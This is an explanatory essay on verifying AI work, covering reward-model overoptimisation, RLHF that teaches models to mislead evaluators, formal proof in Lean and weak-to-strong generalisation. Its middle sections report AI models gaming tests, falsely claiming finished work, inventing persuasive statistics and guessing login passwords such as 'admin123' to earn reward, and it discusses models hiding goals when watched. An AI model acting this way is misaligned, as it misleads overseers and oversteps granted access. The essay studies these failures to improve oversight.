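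Some critics said that this shows only that checking can be hard, and that finding the faults in a chair is still easier than building a better one. They are right, but that does not help a buyer who never thinks about the angle of their neck. People can deal with the halting example by insisting on a proof of the property they care about. The flawed goods are a more serious problem, because nobody can ask for a proof of a property they have not thought of.

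A larger disagreement between Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, depends on this point. By Wentworth's account, Christiano expects AI to go well mainly because people will hand the work of aligning it to AI systems. That plan is reasonable if people can generally check such work, and Wentworth accepts that he would favour it if he shared Christiano's view of checking. But he expects the systems to return research with flaws nobody had thought to look for, as with the keyboard and the fridge. One hard-to-check property would be enough to defeat the plan if people's survival depended on that property. Wentworth still thinks delegating most alignment work has a significant chance of success. Some readers think he has misdescribed his disagreement with Christiano.

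This disagreement also affects how fast they expect AI to improve. If users could easily tell when software was inefficient, somebody would already have fixed most of it. Wentworth thinks they can't, so he expects AI systems to make AI algorithms at least hundreds of times more efficient soon after they become better than people at writing numerical code. By Wentworth's account, Christiano expects smoother progress.

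### Sorting a problem

Both men could accept that some answers are easy to check and others are not, and a person with a particular problem only has to work out which kind it is. Four questions help:

1. Has anyone defined success? Wentworth could not write down what would make a fridge the best one for him in the long run, so no amount of computing could check a recommendation. If people's judgement of the answers is also systematically wrong, the problem is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.
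2. Is there a short certificate? An answer can be its own certificate, as a pair of factors is, or it can come with one, such as a proof.
3. How long does the outcome take to show? Without a certificate, people may have to use the solution and see what happens.
4. Who chooses the hard cases? If chance does, a random sample is a fair guide to the rest. If an opponent does, a thousand successes may reveal little about the case the opponent is saving.

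Suppose a school wants an exam timetable with 20 sessions in which no pupil has two exams at once. This requirement is exact, and the timetable itself is enough to show whether it has been met. If 800 pupils take eight exams each, a computer can check the timetable by comparing 28 pairs of exams for each pupil, or 22,400 in all. Finding a timetable can be very hard, but the check covers every pupil, so the school can safely accept one from any source. If the school wants the fewest possible sessions, it also needs a reason to believe that no shorter timetable exists, which the timetable itself does not provide.

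Researchers could define success for the bison and broccoli diet as fewer heart attacks. No certificate exists, but no opponent is choosing who falls ill, so the researchers can assign people to the diet at random and compare them with others. The result would be reliable but would take years. Measuring cholesterol after three months would be quicker, but cholesterol is a proxy for heart attacks.

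A bank that wants secure login software can state much of what it needs, such as that nobody gets in without the right password. A successful break-in is easy to check and proves that the software is insecure. No evidence that simple can show that the software is secure, unless the developers wrote it in a way that allows a proof. Ordinary use without trouble is weak evidence because attackers choose the hard cases. It would be stronger evidence if skilled people or strong AI systems had tried hard to break in and failed.

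The claim "this model has no hidden goals" does badly on all four questions. Researchers have no agreed definition of a goal inside a neural network. One clear case of the model pursuing a hidden goal would refute the claim, but no known certificate would establish it. The model might act on such a goal only when it had an opportunity that no test had offered, and by then it might be too late to respond. If the model could tell a test from real use, it could also behave well whenever people were checking, so it would in effect be choosing the hard cases. Another thousand hours of good behaviour would then add much less evidence than another thousand patients in a trial of the diet.

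## Setting an objective for something nobody can write down

A training algorithm needs an objective even when nobody can define success exactly. Suppose a hospital wants a system that writes letters explaining test results to patients. The letters should be accurate, clear and kind, but nobody can write a formula that measures kindness.

### Ways to convey a goal

The hospital could start by having staff label old letters as good or bad. Staff then only need to recognise a good letter, but the old letters have to cover the cases the system will handle. If none of them breaks the news of an unexpected cancer, the labels provide very little information about how to write such a letter.

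It could also collect demonstrations, which are letters that skilled doctors write for the model to imitate. This requires more of the doctors, who must be able to write good letters themselves. The model will also copy their habits, so if they bury bad news in the third paragraph, it will too.

Pairwise preferences ask for less. A nurse who could not write either of two letters, or say whether one deserves six or seven out of ten, may still know which she would rather receive. To turn such choices into a reward, developers usually assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each letter a score r, and the chance that a person prefers letter A to letter B depends only on the gap between their scores:

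P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when they differ by one point, and 88% when they differ by two. The reward model is a network that reads a letter and outputs its score. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

The formula assumes that everyone is judging the same quality and that their disagreements are noise. If two thirds of the staff prefer short letters and one third prefer long ones, the best fit scores short letters 0.69 points higher. A system trained on that score will write short letters for everyone, including the patients who needed a long one. Also, no set of scores can fully fit the preferences of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

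People who rely on written principles, such as "tell the patient what happens next", assume that they can put what they care about into words and that whoever applies the words will read them as intended. Principles can also conflict, as kindness and clarity may in a letter about a terminal illness, and somebody then has to weigh them case by case.

A rubric for grading a letter assigns points to each feature in advance, perhaps two for stating the result in the first sentence and one for giving a phone number. Different graders can apply it fairly consistently. But its author has to know every feature that matters and how much each is worth, and a cruel letter could still earn full marks.

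Developers often combine these methods, for example by starting with demonstrations and continuing with preferences. All of them give the hospital a proxy for what people want. It may be accurate for the letters staff have seen, but training will produce letters nobody has seen and favour those that score highest on the proxy.

### What training does to a grader's mistakes

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some arithmetic shows how this can happen even with an accurate grader.

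Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at hard programming problems are correct, and a grader accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 are correct and the grader accepts 19 of them. The other 980 are wrong and it accepts 49. Only 19 of the 68 accepted attempts, or about 28%, are correct. The grader is right 95% of the time, but wrong attempts are so common that the 5% it accepts outnumber the correct ones.

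The result of training depends on which wrong attempts the grader accepts. In a crude form of training, each round would multiply the share of each kind of attempt by the rate at which the grader accepts it. If the grader's mistakes are random, so that every wrong attempt has a 5% chance of being accepted and every correct one has a 95% chance, correct attempts gain on wrong ones by a factor of 19 each round. But suppose the grader makes systematic mistakes, always accepting one kind of wrong attempt, which starts as 5% of the wrong attempts, and rejecting all other kinds. After the first round, the only wrong attempts left are those the grader can't detect. They then gain slightly on correct attempts each round, because the grader accepts all of them but only 95% of the correct ones.

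| Rounds of training | Correct attempts if the grader's mistakes are random | Correct attempts if they are systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 99% | 26% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 3% |

The two graders perform equally well on the untrained model's attempts. With the systematic grader, the acceptance rate jumps from 7% to about 99% after one round and stays there, so a developer who watched only that number would think training had worked. Real training is less tidy, and it can also introduce kinds of error that were absent at the start.

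### Over-optimising a reward model

By 2022 researchers had often seen models get worse as their reward kept rising, but they had rarely measured the effect because each measurement needed so many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of an answer. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

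They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

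- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early improvement and β the later decline. In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stretch beyond the peak, where a higher proxy score means a lower true one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

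Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

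Gao and colleagues explain the curves with an existing classification of Goodhart effects. Part of the shortfall is noise. If a proxy equals true quality plus independent noise that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve, then only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality. More optimisation would still help, so noise of this kind cannot explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and training could then produce answers far longer than anyone wanted. A proxy can also fail if it rewards length because informative answers tend to be long, since adding words does not make an answer informative. A model might also deliberately manipulate its proxy. The researchers thought their own models were too weak to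 do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

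The gold model was right by definition, so none of this captures the further gap between what people approve and what they want.

### Teaching a model to convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that gap with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and in the other it wrote a program. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

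For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one to general votes on chatbot answers. For the programs, they watched how people checked code and found that most tried two or three simple inputs. They therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This measure agreed with human evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. These evaluators earned more for correct judgements and were not told whether an output came from before or after training.

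| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

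The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. The programs also became harder to read after training, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the students caught the earlier model's wrong program, which passed 58% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 27%. The students were no less careful with the trained model's programs, on average spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

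When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Nobody can read 5,000 tokens properly in three minutes, so the question-answering result may apply only to people in a hurry, and slower evaluators might well have done better. But much of the feedback that companies collect comes from people in a hurry. The objection also applies less to the students, who had ten minutes and could run the code.

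An AI judge can make systematic mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker, fixed model as its judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy on unseen problems peaked at about 73% and then fell. Training on the true answers reached 77%. Adding a second AI to argue against each solution reduced the damage. Developers without the researchers' answer key could not have seen accuracy peak, so they would not have known when to stop training.

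### Cheating and false reports in 2026

Impossible tasks can show whether a model has learned to satisfy the check instead of doing the work, because honest effort cannot succeed. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's table, reproduced in the blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, shows that adding an instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5%. The same instruction had lowered the previous version's rate only from 45% to 37.5%.

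OpenAI published a similar result for GPT-5.5. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model an impossible programming task, and in 29% of samples it falsely claimed to have finished, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The 29% cannot be compared with Anthropic's 45%, which counts attempts to cheat rather than false claims.

These rates come from tasks chosen to provoke the behaviour, and ordinary work offers far less incentive to cheat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers normal training episodes. On a large family of coding tasks, about 0.06% of episodes contained cheating that earned a reward, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. In a second comparison, 0.18% of episodes ended with a report that contradicted what the model had done, down from 0.59% for Opus 4.6. But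 every model compared attempted to cheat in at least 20% of episodes. An AI classifier counted the cases, so the figures leave out any cheating it missed.

### Revising the objective

Supporters of learned objectives can reply that nobody has to get the objective right the first time. Developers can watch what a system does, find the fault and correct it, as OpenAI did with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object.

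Anthropic reports that while it was training Mythos 5.1 to operate ordinary computer programs, people reading the model's attempts noticed that some tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password. The model could earn a reward by guessing common passwords, such as "admin123". Anthropic built a separate test with login screens, and every Claude model it tried guessed passwords every time. It then audited all the computer-use tasks, found that about half either rewarded cheating or left room for it, and withdrew those from future training until it could fix them.

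Anthropic had tested new tasks for such faults beforehand, but with older models that were not capable enough to find them. It had also not rechecked old tasks after improving its tests. It has since found that a weaker model can find more of the loopholes if given much more computing time.

Gao and colleagues estimated that, in their setting, if developers split the same amount of training into k stages and fit a new reward model to fresh labels before each one, the final gold score should rise by βd log k. Each doubling of k would therefore add about 0.69βd. They had not tested this, and the formula cannot hold for very large k. It also assumes that the fresh labels are correct. If the labels come from people who already accept 65% of wrong answers, the new reward model will learn the same mistake.

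So revision works when somebody can see the fault. A reader needs no special knowledge to spot a guessed password in a log and object to it. But an invented statistic in a fluent argument may look like an improvement, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be fooled as easily as anyone else. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch, as in the table of the two graders. Repeated correction may then make a system look steadily better without removing its hidden errors.

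Revision can also change what a model attends to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported, and that it tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic thought this tendency had only modest effects on behaviour but was worth watching.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has corrected many errors in physics, where a wrong hypothesis usually fails a test without hurting anyone. They do not expect this to work for deciding whether a very capable AI system is safe to release, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

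The hospital is in a better position because if patients ring up confused, staff can see which letters caused it and change the reward within a week. But if a warm, clear letter leaves a patient thinking a follow-up scan is optional, the patient won't ring, and staff who read the letter may like it as much as the patient did. To find that fault, the hospital would have to count how many patients came back for the scan.

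## Checking by formal proof, tests and measured outcomes

Some checks do not depend on anyone's opinion of an answer. The hospital can count how many patients come back for their scans, a programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can have a computer check each step of a proof. Formal proof is the strictest of these checks, and in 2026 AI systems made it far easier to use.

### How a proof assistant works

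A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the one most popular with mathematicians. A user writes a statement, such as "there are infinitely many primes", in code that has only one possible meaning. A person or an AI system then supplies a proof, in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If someone applies that function to a proof of anything else, Lean reports an error.

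*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean accepts a proof only after a small part of the software, called the kernel, has checked it. The rest of the software can therefore be complicated and even faulty, because a bad proof should fail the kernel's check. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or how long it is. A formal proof is a certificate, like the factors of RSA-896, although it can be enormous.

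Users of Lean can build on Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Translating a published proof into a formal language such as Lean used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems can now do much of this translation, which mathematicians call autoformalisation.

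### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to check that the statement means what they intended.

Suppose a company wants a proof that its sorting program works, and writes this requirement: for every list L, the entries of sort(L) are in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same entries as the input, each the same number of times.

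Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a different kind of example on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it without error, but nobody could prove it. The sorting mistake is more dangerous because the weakened requirement is true and easy to prove.

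A reader also has to know how a statement's terms are defined. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 when both are natural numbers. Experts have carefully reviewed Mathlib's definitions, but some theorems need many definitions that Mathlib doesn't include. Buzzard mentions a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Sometimes the formal proof accompanying a paper proves something other than the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary instead.

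Axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without proving them, also need checking. Lean has three standard ones. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on and exposes any use of "sorry", a keyword that lets a programmer leave a gap in a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends the tool comparator for both. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, where malicious code should do no harm, and exports it as plain data. It then runs the kernel on that data and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

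The kernel can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that a certain simple procedure always ends at 1. Lean had accepted the proof with no gaps. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a bug. Three days after publication, another user reduced the bug to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug report. One safeguard is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has since written a checker, con-leche, and a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem. He has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to.

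A formal check also provides very little evidence that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 that gives −1 and the original gives 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², instead of the one in the written proof.

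Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives where the Lean code uses five, so the Lean result is weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate can't rely on the Lean code as proof of it.

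### Fermat and the finite simple groups

Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and mathematicians had long accepted it when Anthropic announced a complete Lean version in September 2026. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher produced its 13 million lines in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the Lean version follows a 1995 account of the original argument rather than the more modern proof that Buzzard had been formalising.

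Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code. His own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and he told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen it work. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on that machine.

A larger test came in October, when Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and few people could claim to have checked all of it. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math's staff, finished the work in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The theorem survived, but in decades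 of reading, experts had missed errors that a computer check would reject.

This time the statement is harder to check than the proof. Buzzard counts about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and in November he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases that fit no family. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against a definition that describes the wrong group, because the list would then probably be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a definition that lets in too much, because a theorem saying that every group is on the list gets easier to prove as the list gets longer.

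### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026 and released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it.

In this case the statement was the easy part, because people had written it for Mathlib before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the Mathlib work. The statement takes up a couple of lines. In words, it is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then s has real part 1/2 unless it is 1 or a negative even integer.

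Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the same day. In Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he reports these results, among others:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms used | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | Identical, byte for byte |
| Run nanoda, an independently written kernel | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
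| Run con-leche | Accepted after 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Compare the proved statement with Mathlib's | Match |

The next day, the people who maintain the software certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had helped find the proof, but the verdicts came from the checkers, not from Claude. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the checkers again.

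Alessandro Masullo's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written without AI and released on the same day as the one checked in Lean, is a useful comparison. An expert had been reading the 940-page draft for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that about eight hours after its release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

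Alpöge's proof is certain but still poorly understood. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people had digested them, and put this one last. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

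People have started to understand the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that six kernels accepted it. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate about sums over primes and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis.

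People can follow those two steps, but the estimate is harder to follow. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it reduces the estimate to 13 further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. In early December, the complete argument existed only in Lean.

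Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts results checked in Lean but calls this basically an appeal to authority. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that he doesn't know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite, since few reread every proof they depend on. For someone who only needs to know that a result is true, perhaps because another theorem assumes it, a Lean check gives better grounds than a referee's report could. Someone who hopes to use the proof's method on a new problem will have to wait for an explanation of it.

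### Tests and answer keys

Most useful work has no formal statement to prove, so people check it against examples with known answers. These answers can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark made from real bugs in open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of the bug and writes a fix, which the benchmark tests automatically. It was long a standard measure of how well models could program. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

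Those two faults can make each other worse. Suppose a test requires the exact wording of the error message in the original repair, but the description never mentions that wording. A model that has memorised the original repair will pass, while one that works out its own will fail. A model could therefore score higher because it has memorised more repairs, without being any better at working them out.

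Answer keys written by experts can also contain errors. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 of the final answers right, for under $3 each on average. The researchers had at first marked several of those answers wrong, before finding that the errors were in the human solutions.

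This should happen more often as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4% of 1,000 questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model that gets half the questions wrong will disagree with the key about 500 times and be right in only about 20 of those cases. A model that gets 2% wrong will disagree with it about 60 times and be right in about 39 of them. Disagreements with the second model are therefore more likely to come from the key's mistakes than the model's, and marking by the key alone would count those 39 or so correct answers as wrong.

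Researchers can recheck the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise the model's score. If the same misconception leads to the same wrong answer in both, nobody will recheck it. A fair audit would also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

### Experiments as verifiers

Experiments can check solutions to some problems even when nobody knows the answer in advance. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target molecule. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets, and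 about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

An 11% success rate can be very useful in a laboratory, where a failed design does little harm, though it would be unacceptable for bridges. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90). Nobody has to understand the model's reasoning or trust its confidence, because researchers can identify the successful designs by experiment.

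However, the experiment tests only whether a protein binds its target in a dish. A protein that does may also bind other things, break down in the blood or do nothing for the disease, so binding is only a proxy for whether it would work as a treatment.

### What measurement cannot reach

Measurements that more closely match what people want usually take longer. A laboratory can quickly test whether a drug binds to its target, but finding out whether the drug prolongs life takes years. By then the developers may have replaced the system that designed the drug, so the result would apply to a system that nobody uses any more. Wei's "verifier's law" assumes checks that take seconds, and a check that takes years is almost useless as a training signal.

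The effort required also limits measurement, partly because an outcome can have several causes. If more patients return for their scans after the hospital changes its letters, the reason might be a new bus route. To find out, the hospital could send the old letter to half the patients, chosen at random, and the new one to the rest. It would then need enough patients to tell a real difference from chance, and would have to keep sending some of them a letter it believed to be worse.

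Detecting rare harms requires far larger samples. If a harm has probability p in each use, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 uses without a death, a risk of one death in 1,000 uses is still barely consistent with the record. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a driverless car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death for this method to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A major change to the car's software could make much of that record irrelevant. The calculation also assumes that future journeys resemble past ones.

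Some outcomes are too dangerous to produce on purpose. To check whether a system for running a nuclear reactor prevents meltdowns, engineers use simulations, tests of single components and trials with a person ready to take over, because it would be irresponsible to leave the system in charge and wait. Somebody still has to judge whether these safer substitutes are close enough to real operation.

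## Training a stronger system on a weaker supervisor's labels

For many tasks, nobody can check an answer with a proof, a fair set of tests or an outcome they can wait for, so training has to rely on a supervisor who is often wrong. Some researchers hope that a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can still outperform that supervisor, as pupils sometimes outgrow a mediocre teacher.

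### Measuring what the student gains

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, named this effect and devised a way to study it at OpenAI with existing models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large one for a system that people cannot check. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on true labels, then use it to label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
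2. Train the large model, called the student, on those labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Here the method's score is the student's, and the baseline is the small model's. For example, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to supervise the much larger Qwen-14B on SciQ, a set of science questions where the task is to say whether a proposed answer is right. GPT-2 scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%, so

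PGR = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7 ≈ 46%

The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that imitated GPT-2 perfectly would have a PGR of zero, because it would imitate GPT-2's mistakes too.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an excuse is reasonable, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

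Burns and colleagues also tested reward modelling for RLHF, using people's preferences between ChatGPT answers. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest to what developers would need from the method, so the poor result matters more than the good ones on language questions. They concluded that RLHF would probably work badly for superhuman models without further research.

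The most effective way they found to improve the results on language questions was to let the student overrule its supervisor. Each training target became a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own prediction, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. For the largest students, the student's prediction eventually had a weight of 75%. If the supervisor gave an answer a 20% chance of being right and the student's prediction rounded to yes, the target was 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this "confidence loss" raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

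The confidence loss can help only if the student's own answers are mostly right. When Lang and colleagues tried it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the student scored 62.2%, below its GPT-2 supervisor's 64.9%. No other improvement worked on every task either. Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor, helped in chess but did not improve reward modelling in early trials.

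### Why a student can do better than its teacher

Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 30% of them wrong at random. A student model trained on a lot of text can already tell praise from complaint, so the labels only need to show it which distinction to make. The random mistakes follow no pattern that it could learn. But if the supervisor always mistakes sarcasm for praise, a student that can recognise sarcasm can learn to make the same mistake.

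Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ with two equally accurate sets of faulty labels. One set came from a supervisor built from a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce every mistake, and it ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. They made the other set by flipping true labels at random, and the student trained on it became far more accurate than the labels.

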